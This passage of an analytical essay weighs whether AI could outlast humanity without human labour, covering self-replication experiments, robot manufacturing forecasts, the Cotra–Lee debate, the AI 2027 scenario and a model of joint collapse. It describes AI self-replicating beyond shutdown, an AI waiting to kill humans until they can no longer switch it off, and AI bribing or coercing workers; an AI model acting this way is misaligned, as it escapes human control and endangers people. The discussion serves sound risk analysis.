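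In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading program that ran its AI model on the computers it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) then asked whether cheap household devices could serve as hosts. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. According to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly 100 words every six minutes.

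In a separate test on a simulated network, the open model GLM-5.2 set up a working AI model on all eight target machines in four trials out of five. Smaller models managed many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected the smaller models to catch up by the end of 2026. They predicted that a population of models spreading this way would double only every few days but would have no central point where anyone could shut it off.

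Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the programs, that the instructions had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). His objections are good reasons to doubt that such a program would spread widely today, but they matter less for premise 2, which is about whether a system could last if it did spread. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, notes a physical limit on large models, which take so much computing power to run that their secret spread would be easy to detect.

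### Why copying software is not enough

The best way to defend premise 2 is to accept all these results and point out that none of the experiments produced a computer. The models moved onto machines that people had built and connected to power. Copying lets a system survive the loss of particular machines, but the number of working machines still limits the number of running copies.

A population of copies on the television boxes, for example, could grow from one device to two million in about two months if it doubled every three days. That is roughly the peak size of Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices. Wallstreetcn reports Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a network would have the computing power of about 40 data-centre chips. Once the network reached that size, the copies would have nowhere left to spread, and their number would fall as the boxes broke. People would find it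 very hard to switch off a network spread across millions of homes one device at a time, but it would stop when the local grid did, sooner than a data centre would, because the boxes have no diesel generators.

In an essay on the blog Economics from the Top Down, Blair Fix gives a deeper reason to expect that machines will not make their own replacements. Fix borrows the phrase "competence without comprehension" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Bacteria, for example, survive in extreme places without understanding biochemistry, because evolution produced that ability through trial and error, with little role for intelligence. Fix therefore sees no reason why a machine that is good at language or mathematics should also be able to feed and repair itself. When Fix was writing, nobody knew how to build a robot that could repair its own circuits and forage for energy. Fix would bet that self-sustaining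 machines would have to start as something like an artificial cell and evolve for a billion years, and thinks they would more likely go extinct along the way.

This explains why intelligence alone doesn't raise the replacement rate, and it is a strong argument against assuming that a clever program will somehow acquire a body. It is weaker as a prediction, because people designed and built chip factories and power stations in decades, and a machine that learned to operate them would not need to repeat the evolution of the cell. Premise 3 concerns whether AI could do that work without people.

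Hintze also questions the standard of self-sufficiency. No organism makes everything it needs. Humans have to get certain amino acids from food, and a virus relies on its host for its entire metabolism and copying machinery. A lineage that depends on its surroundings can still survive for a very long time if those surroundings last. Bacteria may need little more than water and a source of chemical energy, but today's AI depends on an electricity grid and a chip industry that need constant work, so Fix's conclusion survives this objection for now.

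Genetic variation also gives living things a protection that copied software lacks. An antibiotic that kills most of a bacterial colony may spare a few cells with a useful mutation, and these then multiply. Exact copies of a model's weights lack this variation, so a flaw that disables one copy may disable them all, which is another common-cause failure. Variation is hard to add safely. Hintze built a tiny language model that reproduced by writing out the program needed to train its offspring. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, and the other 17 all had fatal errors. A larger model taught its offspring from its own output, but the offspring recovered only about a third of the parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests.

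AI agents can adapt without evolving. Nolan reports that when small models in Zhou and Freeman's study left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A model might also copy its weights exactly and then train each copy further on slightly different data. Hintze considers this the most plausible way for a large model to reproduce and keep adapting, but has not tested it.

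## When AI could do without human labour

An AI model that copies itself onto another computer still relies on the people who built that computer. Premise 3 is that keeping a dangerous system going takes human labour. Hardly anyone disputes this for today's AI, but forecasters disagree about how long it will remain true. Some expect AI and robots to take over all of this work within about ten years, while others think it will take half a century, if it happens at all.

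### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR described a milestone she called a completely self-sufficient AI population. AI systems would reach it if they, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died at once. Cotra wanted a clearer target for forecasts than "artificial general intelligence", which is defined so loosely that people disagree about whether it already exists.

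The most urgent job would be keeping the power on. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and lines, look after the buildings that house the chips, and replace equipment as it wore out. The AI population could grow for a while through software alone, since a more efficient model lets the same chips run more copies, but Cotra expects those efficiency gains to run out. To make more chips, robots would have to mine quartz, refine it into silicon, slice the silicon into wafers and etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would then have to build data centres for the chips and power plants to supply them. Robots would also have to make and replace the tools used at each step, including the roughly 100,000 parts in one of the most advanced lithography machines, as well as their own parts.

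Over longer periods, the AIs would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as solar storms. Cotra thought this would eventually require science well beyond what humans know. She said clearly that the AI of January 2026 could do none of this.

An AI able to do all the work would also need robots already in place to do it. Suppose an AI could operate every machine in the chain, but people still built and maintained the power stations. If everyone died, the AI would have to build robots and get them to the power stations before the electricity failed, which could happen within a day. Cotra allows that the AI might find a creative way out. She also expects the gap between ability and use to last at most a couple of years, because AI companies and chip designers are already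 automating their own work as fast as they can and could buy up or replace slower suppliers. This seems plausible for chip companies but less convincing for mines and power stations, which need permits and whose owners may be in no hurry to dismiss their staff.

Premise 3 could fail somewhat before AI reaches Cotra's milestone, which is stricter than necessary in one respect. The milestone requires a self-sufficient population that could grow indefinitely, but an AI could survive the loss of humanity if it became self-sufficient before its existing machines wore out. An AI with its own solar power, some capable robots and warehouses full of spare parts would have years to learn how to make chips, since half of its existing chips would last seven years even at the harsh 9% failure rate. It would need working robots and a power supply long before it needed a chip factory.

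### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thought that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She expected that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, the AIs would probably survive and keep developing for centuries. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagreed with her on Twitter, and in June 2026 the magazine Asterisk published a longer debate between them, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Their forecasts in it hardly overlap. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at under 10%. His median forecast was fifty years, and he gave a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

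Lee's main reason is that physical technology keeps taking longer than people expect, himself included. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to look at Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee could not name a missing breakthrough. He guessed that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that each delivery earned too little to pay for rapid growth. He gave Waymo's driverless cars as a similar example. Ten years ago their software handled about 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

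These examples are good evidence against assuming that a working prototype will soon be common. They are weaker evidence about chip factories, because delivering a student's lunch earns very little, while AI companies will pay a great deal for more chips. Lee did not think anyone was close to building the first robot with all the relevant human abilities, and he estimated that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from that robot to 100 million or a billion that were cheap and easy to repair.

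### Robot hands and robot repairs

Factories already produce humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because of the AI that controls them. If she is right, a better model could make existing robots useful almost at once. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* supports her view, arguing that an AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, must already understand space, physics and real-time control well enough to operate machinery. Such an AI would still need good machinery, and Lee doubts that today's robots are good enough.

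His first doubt is about hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely in many directions. Lee says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that robots lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so developers have no such data to train them on. Others reply that different sensors might work instead, much as driverless cars add lidar and radar to cameras that see less well than human eyes. Cotra asked whether a company with $100 million to spend could build a great robot hand today, or whether nobody knows how.

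Lee also thinks that good hands may matter less if robots become cheap and reliable. People could redesign machines with bigger knobs, for instance, so that clumsy robots could do a lot of work. He is more worried about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, it won't be worth buying.

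Robot production is growing quickly. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had doubled every six months since 2022. But they thought this trend was probably misleading, since it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. They trusted the figures for four-legged robots more, because customers buy those for inspection and security work. Manufacturers made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, with output doubling every ten months.

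The first serious shortage is likely to be of gears. A small electric motor spins fast but pushes weakly, so each major joint needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that trades speed for strength. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The world makes about three million of one common type each year. If each robot uses six of that type, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators (the motors and other parts that produce movement) in each hand. If most manufacturers chose hands that complex, the number of reducers in each robot could triple or more, and the industry might have to choose between better hands and more robots for a few years.

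Reducers are much easier to make than chips, though, and Chinese firms are already expanding. Denain and Rivière imagined that robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027 and that money was no obstacle. They thought factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million was plausible.

These are numbers of robots made, and the number at work also depends on how long they last:

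robots at work = robots made per year × average working life in years

If factories built 10 million robots a year and each lasted ten years, the workforce would eventually reach 100 million. It would be 10 million if they lasted a year, and only about 190,000 if they lasted a week. Making robots more durable can therefore enlarge the workforce as much as building more factories. This makes Lee's worry important, but the working lives he mentioned were illustrations rather than measurements.

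Frequent breakdowns would matter less if robots could repair one another. Suppose each robot breaks down after a week of continuous work and another robot takes eight hours to fix it. Repairs would use about 5% of the robots' working time (8 hours out of 168). Even robots that did nothing but repairs would fall behind if each repair took more than 168 hours. Lee accepted that an AI needing only a thousand robots could cope with weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing them. Spare parts would be a bigger problem for a large workforce, because a steady supply of elbow motors requires a motor factory, a copper mine and much else.

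Lee suggested that machines made of steel and plastic may never match some of the body's abilities. A cut finger heals, and no manufacturer knows how to make a part that does the same. He compared this with flight, where aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways, but engineers are still far from building something that flies on as little energy as a bird and can land on a branch.

Cotra took this as a reason to expect self-sufficient AI sooner. A very capable AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copied themselves. It might then skip humanoid robots. In her January essay, she imagined AIs eventually running inside microscopic machines that resembled bacteria, were built from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and could double in number within hours.

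This route would avoid almost every problem with motors and gears. But it replaces a manufacturing problem with an unsolved scientific one, and a cell that can copy itself is still very far from one that can run an AI. Designing such a cell could be far quicker than the billion years of evolution that Blair Fix expected, though nobody can say how much quicker. Lee agreed that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thought it could take decades.

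### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people have never written down. To explain why it matters for chips, Lee imagined that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thought it could quite possibly take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

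TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees. Its expansion abroad is a mild version of Lee's experiment. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first plant in Arizona by about a year because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. TSMC had the designs, the money and the same suppliers as at home, but it still needed people who had done the job before. The delay was about a year rather than decades because those people were alive and willing to travel.

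Cotra gave two reasons to think that AI could get round the problem. Companies might train AI on the tacit knowledge, because automating the work of a chip engineer would be very profitable. Or AI might become so good at learning in general that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve through trial and error.

They disagreed about the profits. Lee asked whether a chip factory would run much faster without people. If not, the owner would save only the salaries, and Lee assumed that factories had already automated most of the routine work. The remaining workers are there partly to deal with unfamiliar breakdowns. Collier and Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained staff is a common complaint about building plants in the United States. Lee agreed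 that more factories would be profitable, but he returned to tacit knowledge, which might be why new factories are so hard to staff.

It makes a large difference whether the AI learned from people before an attack or had to learn alone afterwards. A chip takes about three months to make. An AI that could judge its work only by testing finished chips would get four attempts a year, so twenty successive rounds of correction would take five years. It could go much faster by running many experiments in parallel and checking each step separately. Even if it took the full five years, 62% of its old chips would still work, assuming 9% of the remaining chips failed each year. But relearning takes decades in Lee's thought experiment, and after thirty years only about 6% of the chips would be left at that rate, and wear would probably have destroyed most of those.

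### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and pay a person to do the rest. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do most of the work if someone puts a box of parts next to it. A self-driving lorry still needs somebody to unload it. People and robots could keep working together like this for a long time, because the combination costs less than a robot that can do everything.

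Cotra asked Lee about an easier milestone, an AI population that needed only a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do what the AI told them. Lee thought that AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people put up with it. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. Somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables and cut timber in remote forests. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone at that mine has to do whatever the robots can't.

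As automation spreads, the number of people an AI needs would depend less on the total amount of work left over and more on the number of places where some of it has to be done. If machines took over 99% of the work of a hundred people at one mine, each would have about five minutes of work left in an eight-hour shift, and one person could do all of it. If the hundred people worked at a hundred different sites, each site might still need its own person, at least on call, unless the work could wait for someone to travel there.

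Cotra and Lee both guessed that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, though neither had counted them. Thirty million people would be about 0.4% of the world's population. Cotra wants researchers to measure the number properly and track it each year, by mapping which tasks people and machines do at every stage from the mine to the data centre. She cares less about when the number reaches zero than about the stages before that, because an AI that needed only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, might be able to bribe or coerce enough of them. A Japanese study has listed 21 technologies that a self-sustaining AI society would need, but its difficulty estimates came from a language model, so they are poor evidence about when those technologies might arrive.

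The two also said what would change their minds. Both would watch how many humanoid robots there are and how well they work, and Lee would especially watch the cost of buying and repairing them. Cotra would look for steady improvement in robot hands and general-purpose control software, and would expect a longer wait if the software made no progress at all. If factories filled up with specialised robots while humanoids stayed rare, Lee would conclude that people were still essential, because someone would have to do the tasks the machines didn't cover, while Cotra would count any automation of the chain as progress towards self-sufficiency, whatever kind of robot did the work.

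The figures for 2025 are mixed evidence against Lee's view. He said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing, and output is doubling every six months. But his reasoning was about robots that people buy to do work, and few of these humanoids are bought for that.

### How fast a machine industry could grow

The first robots able to replace human workers would be far too few to run an industry. How long premise 3 then remained true would depend on how quickly they could build more robots, factories and mines.

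Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, through phones or earpieces, and makes them perhaps ten times as productive overall. Robots then replace the workers and begin to build more robots. In the last stage, extremely small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster. The process would start later and move more slowly than the improvement of AI software. A developer can run millions of copies of a new model straight away, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years.

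Forethought made two estimates of how long the robots would take to double in number at the start of the second stage. The first is based on American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they could reproduce those buildings and equipment in about two years, and Forethought thought AI management could cut this to a year or less. The second estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year, because it never sleeps and is more productive than average. It would earn back its price in five months. After allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly and for savings on human staff, Forethought again arrived at about a year.

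Both calculations assume that robots can already do every physical job as well as people, which Lee doubts. The factory estimate also counts only the equipment inside manufacturing. Factories buy their ore, electricity and transport from other industries, so an economy of machines would have to double its mines, power stations and railways as well. A year therefore looks optimistic for the first doubling.

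If Forethought is right that one robot could do the work of six people, five million robots could replace 30 million workers. Denain and Rivière thought it plausible that factories could make that many humanoids a year by about 2030. The number of robots might then be less of a constraint than their skill, durability and location.

The best-known scenario in which AI quickly becomes able to do without human labour is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In its darker ending, a fictional AI called Agent-5 is far better than any human at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. The United States and China, each afraid of losing an arms race, set up special economic zones where AI plans everything and the usual regulations don't apply. Displaced workers move there for the high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most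 of the new factories make equipment for further factories. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. They could double their output in about a year on their own, and they grow even faster by buying supplies from the human economy. By early 2030 robots and factories have filled the zones and part of the ocean, and a successor to Agent-5 kills nearly everyone that summer.

The AI in this story depends on people until at least 2028. At the end of 2027 it decides against an open coup because humans could probably still shut it down, and it kills them only when machines can do all their work. So *AI 2027* is consistent with premise 3, but it describes how the premise might stop being true within about two years.

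That is very fast by historical standards. Denain and Rivière thought that humanoid output might reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. A million a month would be 60 times that rate, a year later. In the emergencies they studied, the fastest growth was in American synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when output rose by a factor of 4.65 a year. The comparison is rough, since the robots in *AI 2027* come in many forms and the world already makes 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. The AI Futures Project would also reply that no superintelligence ran the war economy. It expected governments to convert existing car factories, and pointed out that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year.

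Shahin Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks that such scenarios mistake the hard part for the easy one. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that they contain tens of thousands of words on how an AI might become superintelligent and misaligned, but only a few vague paragraphs on how it would kill people. Kaveh accepts that a robot collective could surpass humans, but objects to treating the physical world like a computer to be hacked or a chessboard, where the smarter player can be sure of winning. Hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, however clever the planner is.

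This is a strong objection to any story in which an AI kills everyone first and builds its industry afterwards. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where people spend two years digging, shipping and building for the AI because it pays them well. The world's merchant ships already carry about 12 billion tonnes of cargo a year, so an AI that could pay for space on them would not need its own fleet at first. But once the machine economy outgrew the human one, it would need its own ships, mines and power plants, and Kaveh's bottlenecks would apply in full.

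George Hotz, whose company comma sells a device about as complicated as a mobile phone, makes a similar complaint from experience. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) mocks a different scenario, which included a picture of a data centre in the ocean, and asks whether the designers had thought about barnacles. Hotz says that in real hardware work, the supplier sends the wrong part, or the part fails after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the soldering oven. Hotz considers these problems manageable, but doesn't think human slowness causes most of the delay. A cargo ship from China takes three weeks whoever placed the order, and a chip takes three months even though people hardly touch it.

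These delays hardly affect how much a working industry can produce. A factory that takes three months to make a chip can still finish thousands of chips every day, because it has many batches in progress at once. The delays would not rule out a doubling time of a year, but they do rule out one of weeks with today's methods. They also slow down learning, since an AI might have to wait months to find out whether a new process worked. Hotz's examples therefore count most against an AI that has to invent or relearn a lot of technology. Hotz does not think the change is impossible, and thinks machines, or some mixture of machines and people, will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

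Much of the argument about *AI 2027* has been about software instead. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, distinguishes bottlenecks that slow the improvement of AI, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, from those that slow automation, such as the time it takes to build a factory. Progress on software at first fell behind the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The scenario was also faster than most of its authors expected. When they published it, their median dates for the arrival of very advanced AI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

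In November 2026 the same group became much more confident about the software. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They calculated that this put AI's effect on the pace of research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

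White-collar work doesn't include repairing a transformer or unloading a lorry, so this forecast does little to answer the objections of Kaveh, Hotz and Lee. Lee had already told Cotra that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he still gave self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within twenty. The November forecast makes it more urgent to know how long it would take to automate all other work once office work is automated.

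Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, considers this gap the centre of the dispute about AI risk. She asks how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028. People who believe in a fast takeoff expect AI to improve itself enormously within months and then to invent centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, AI can't speed up that much until robots have automated the physical side of chipmaking too, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, just somewhat faster research.

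In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain think nobody has done the work needed to choose between these views. Researchers have studied how good AI might become, but hardly anyone has studied how hard it would be for AI to build particular technologies. They suggest picking one technology, specifying what the AI can do and how many copies there are, and then estimating how long the job would take. The only public example they could think of was by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour and found the system could double in weeks. This suggests that energy might not hold a machine industry back for long. Nobody has done the same for chipmaking, which is probably the hardest part of such an industry to rebuild without people.

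The speed of takeoff would also affect how much warning people had before premise 3 failed. In a slow takeoff, robots would visibly take over mines, power stations and chip plants for years beforehand, and the number of workers Cotra wants to track would be falling. In a fast takeoff, that number might still be in the tens of millions a few months before it reached zero.

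## Whether an attack on people would destroy the attacker

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as a scenario in which everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". A year later Jeffrey Heninger stated premise 4 in its simplest form when he replied on the AI Impacts blog that, in a society like today's, the AI would be committing suicide. The dead would include everyone who runs the power plants, replaces broken parts and makes the chips.

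Yudkowsky and Heninger had different stages of AI in mind. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where the image appears, the AI first gains powers "independent of human infrastructure". Yudkowsky's example is an AI that emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a tiny factory, which builds machines the size of bacteria. These run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, spread around the world and enter people's blood. An AI that could do this would have little use for the electricity grid by the time everyone died. Heninger's AI still needs the grid, and chips that he expects to last five to seven years. Nobody has built anything like Yudkowsky's factory, so Heninger is right about an attack today, but this doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about a much more capable AI.

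If everyone dies at once, nobody is left to work, so premise 4 is true by definition. The premise is much less certain if the attacker can choose whom to kill and when.

### Learning the work before the attack

The first objection Heninger considered was that the AI could work out how to run its supply chain after the attack. He agreed that it might, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk but not remove it, since most people have excellent hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

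A commenter complained that Heninger had not tried to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems, and so had overlooked obvious ways to reduce them. An AI could stockpile spare parts, design chips that are simpler to manufacture, or wait until it had enough automated industry to give it years to learn the rest. These are good suggestions, but spare parts and simpler chips wouldn't keep the electricity on.

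An AI would be safer if it tested the skills it needed to survive without people before attacking them, but Heninger argues that people would notice the tests. He thinks it is much harder to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals than whether it is making semiconductors or running its own power grid. He adds that people might ask an AI to prove it could rebuild itself, perhaps by designing self-replicating spacecraft, but that this request would be obviously dangerous.

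But people can notice something without objecting to it. In the discussion under *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, one reader pointed out that Uber needed human drivers to make money while it was trying to develop driverless cars. That didn't stop Uber, and the drivers kept driving. Similarly, an AI wouldn't have to rehearse in secret if chip companies and electricity suppliers were paying it to practise. Heninger's answer works well against a hidden test but is weak against automation that companies carry out openly for profit.

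A LessWrong post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, describes a scenario in which an AI prepares in secret, without microscopic machines or vast intelligence. The AI takes over one country, rules through human puppets, and spends about a year building robots that build more robots, mostly underground. It then attacks the rest of the world with nuclear weapons, swarms of drones and many engineered diseases released at once. According to the post, though, other countries would attack the robot industry if they found it, and the industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy.

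That makes it hard to believe the plan could work on its own timetable. A country with 5% of the world's industry would need more than four doublings to match the whole, which would take over four years even at the optimistic rate of one doubling a year. It would probably also need chipmaking equipment from abroad. But according to the post, an AI without robots could still kill everybody and itself, or rule the world by enslaving people. It would need its own industry only to keep running in a world without humans.

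### Sparing the people who do the work

Instead of replacing skilled workers, an AI could coerce or persuade them. Heninger accepted this too, but thought it would be much harder than winning over a small group the AI had picked. The people it needs live all over the world and have different beliefs and loyalties. This answer is strong while AI depends on tens of millions of people, as Cotra and Lee guess it does today, but it weakens as that number falls.

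In principle, an attack could kill almost everyone and still leave enough workers to keep the AI running. If AI depends on 30 million people, a disease that killed 99% of humanity would leave more than twice that many alive. But most of the survivors would not be the workers it needs. If the disease killed at random, a power station with a staff of 100 would have one survivor on average, and about 37% of such stations would have none. The AI would have to protect particular workers, perhaps with a vaccine, and also the farmers, doctors and water engineers who keep those workers alive. So premise 4 is nearly true of indiscriminate killing on this scale, but not of an attack by an AI that can choose who survives.

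An AI with enough control could also kill people in stages. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction: extinction as a goal, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. It would need the last because some people would survive the first attack, and it would have to hunt them down after society had begun to collapse.

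Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control could order one part of the population to kill another, or give a small group a false reason to make weapons. It could also keep the workers it needed until it had replaced them. This reply assumes that the AI has already gained control, which is the hardest step. If an AI did gain control, though, premise 4 would protect the workers only temporarily.

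Workers whom an AI needs might also refuse to cooperate. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much leverage this threat gives them. If several groups can give the AI the same help, they undercut one another, and each ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. The staff of one power station among many would therefore have little leverage unless they joined a union that represented every station, which could give them a lot.

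Even united workers would lose leverage as the AI became more independent. Let θ be the share of its full output that the AI could produce without people. An AI that didn't care about people at all would give them at most 1 − θ of the available resources, because their help is worth no more than that to it. If AI has made each unit of resources four times as productive in human hands, then under Mohseni's formula people need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Mutual need can secure that quarter only while θ is below 75%, so it can stop protecting people's standard of living well before the AI is fully independent.

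*The AI Apocalypse Myth* says that expecting AIs to destroy humanity is as silly as expecting humans to eradicate their own mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy. Mohseni offers a good counterexample in *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job. The number of horses and mules in the United States also fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The post itself predicts that AIs will outgrow their need for people, as children outgrow their need for parents, and expresses trust that they won't then murder the parents. That may be right, but people's safety would then depend on the AIs' goodwill rather than on the fragility of their machines.

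### A model of joint collapse

Korhonen (2026), in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, turned the suicide argument into a small interactive model. It asks whether an AI could build its own industry before its attack on human civilisation destroyed the computers it runs on. The model follows human industrial capacity H, machine industrial capacity M and working computing capacity C, each on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Three equations give the speed at which these quantities change. The first is for human industry:

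dH/dt = rH·H·(1 − H) − D(M)·H

Here rH is the rate at which human industry recovers from damage, and the factor 1 − H stops it from growing past its maximum. D is the rate at which the AI disrupts it. D depends on M because an AI may hold back until its own industry is mature. The second equation is for machine industry:

dM/dt = rM·C·S(H,M)·(1 − M) − δM·M

Machine industry grows at a rate set by rM, provided it has both computers to direct it (C) and industrial support to supply it (S). It loses a share δM of its capacity to wear in each unit of time. In the third equation, computing capacity moves up or down towards the level of support, at a speed set by rC:

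dC/dt = rC·(S(H,M) − C)

The support S can come from human industry, machine industry or both. Machines provide little of it at first, but their contribution rises sharply around what Korhonen calls the industrial-closure threshold, the level at which they can begin to replace human industry.

Suppose first that the AI disrupts human industry at a constant rate D. Human industry stops changing when recovery and disruption balance, so that rH·(1 − H) = D. It therefore settles at

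H = 1 − D/rH

if D is smaller than rH. An attack that proceeds at half the speed of recovery leaves half of human industry standing, and one at 90% of that speed leaves a tenth. If D is as large as rH or larger, human industry collapses towards zero. It never quite reaches zero in the model, so it could always grow back if the attack stopped. Real survivors might not be so lucky.

Machine industry has a similar balance point. Once computing capacity has caught up with support (C = S), it settles at

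M = rM·S²/(rM·S² + δM)

If rM = 0.2 and δM = 0.05, values chosen only for illustration, M settles at 0.80 with full support and at 0.26 if support falls to 0.3. The drop is steep because the rate of building depends on support twice, once for the factories and once for the computers that direct them, so cutting support by 70% cuts the rate by 91%.

But machine industry (M) might not stay at 0.26, because support (S) depends on it. Suppose human industry is gone, the closure threshold is 0.5, and machine industry at that level provides half of full support. In each unit of time, building adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 and wear removes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the two cancel out. If support rises steeply enough around the threshold, machine industry above 0.5 will grow to nearly 0.8, but below 0.5 it will shrink to almost nothing and the computers will be lost too.

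Whether the AI survives then depends on when it attacks. With full support from human industry, M would take about 3.9 units of time to rise from zero to 0.5. Korhonen's units are arbitrary, but suppose one unit is a year. An AI that wiped out human industry after two years would have an M of about 0.31 and would destroy itself. If it waited six years, its M would be about 0.62 and it would survive.

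Korhonen's model can end in several ways. In joint collapse, the outcome expected under the suicide argument, human industry fails before machine industry can replace it, and computing capacity then fails too. In what Korhonen calls machine industrial closure, the machines pass the threshold in time and the AI can do without people. In a third outcome, human industry recovers fast enough to survive and the AI goes on depending on it. In a fourth, the AI relies on a mixture of human and machine industry. Users can change the outcome by adjusting the strength of the attack, the speed of machine building, the length of the delay, the threshold or the rate of human recovery.

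Korhonen says that the parameter values are illustrations, not estimates, and that the model gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether joint collapse is likely. It does show that the suicide argument holds only if the AI depends on people at the start and the attack does its damage faster than the AI can build replacements.

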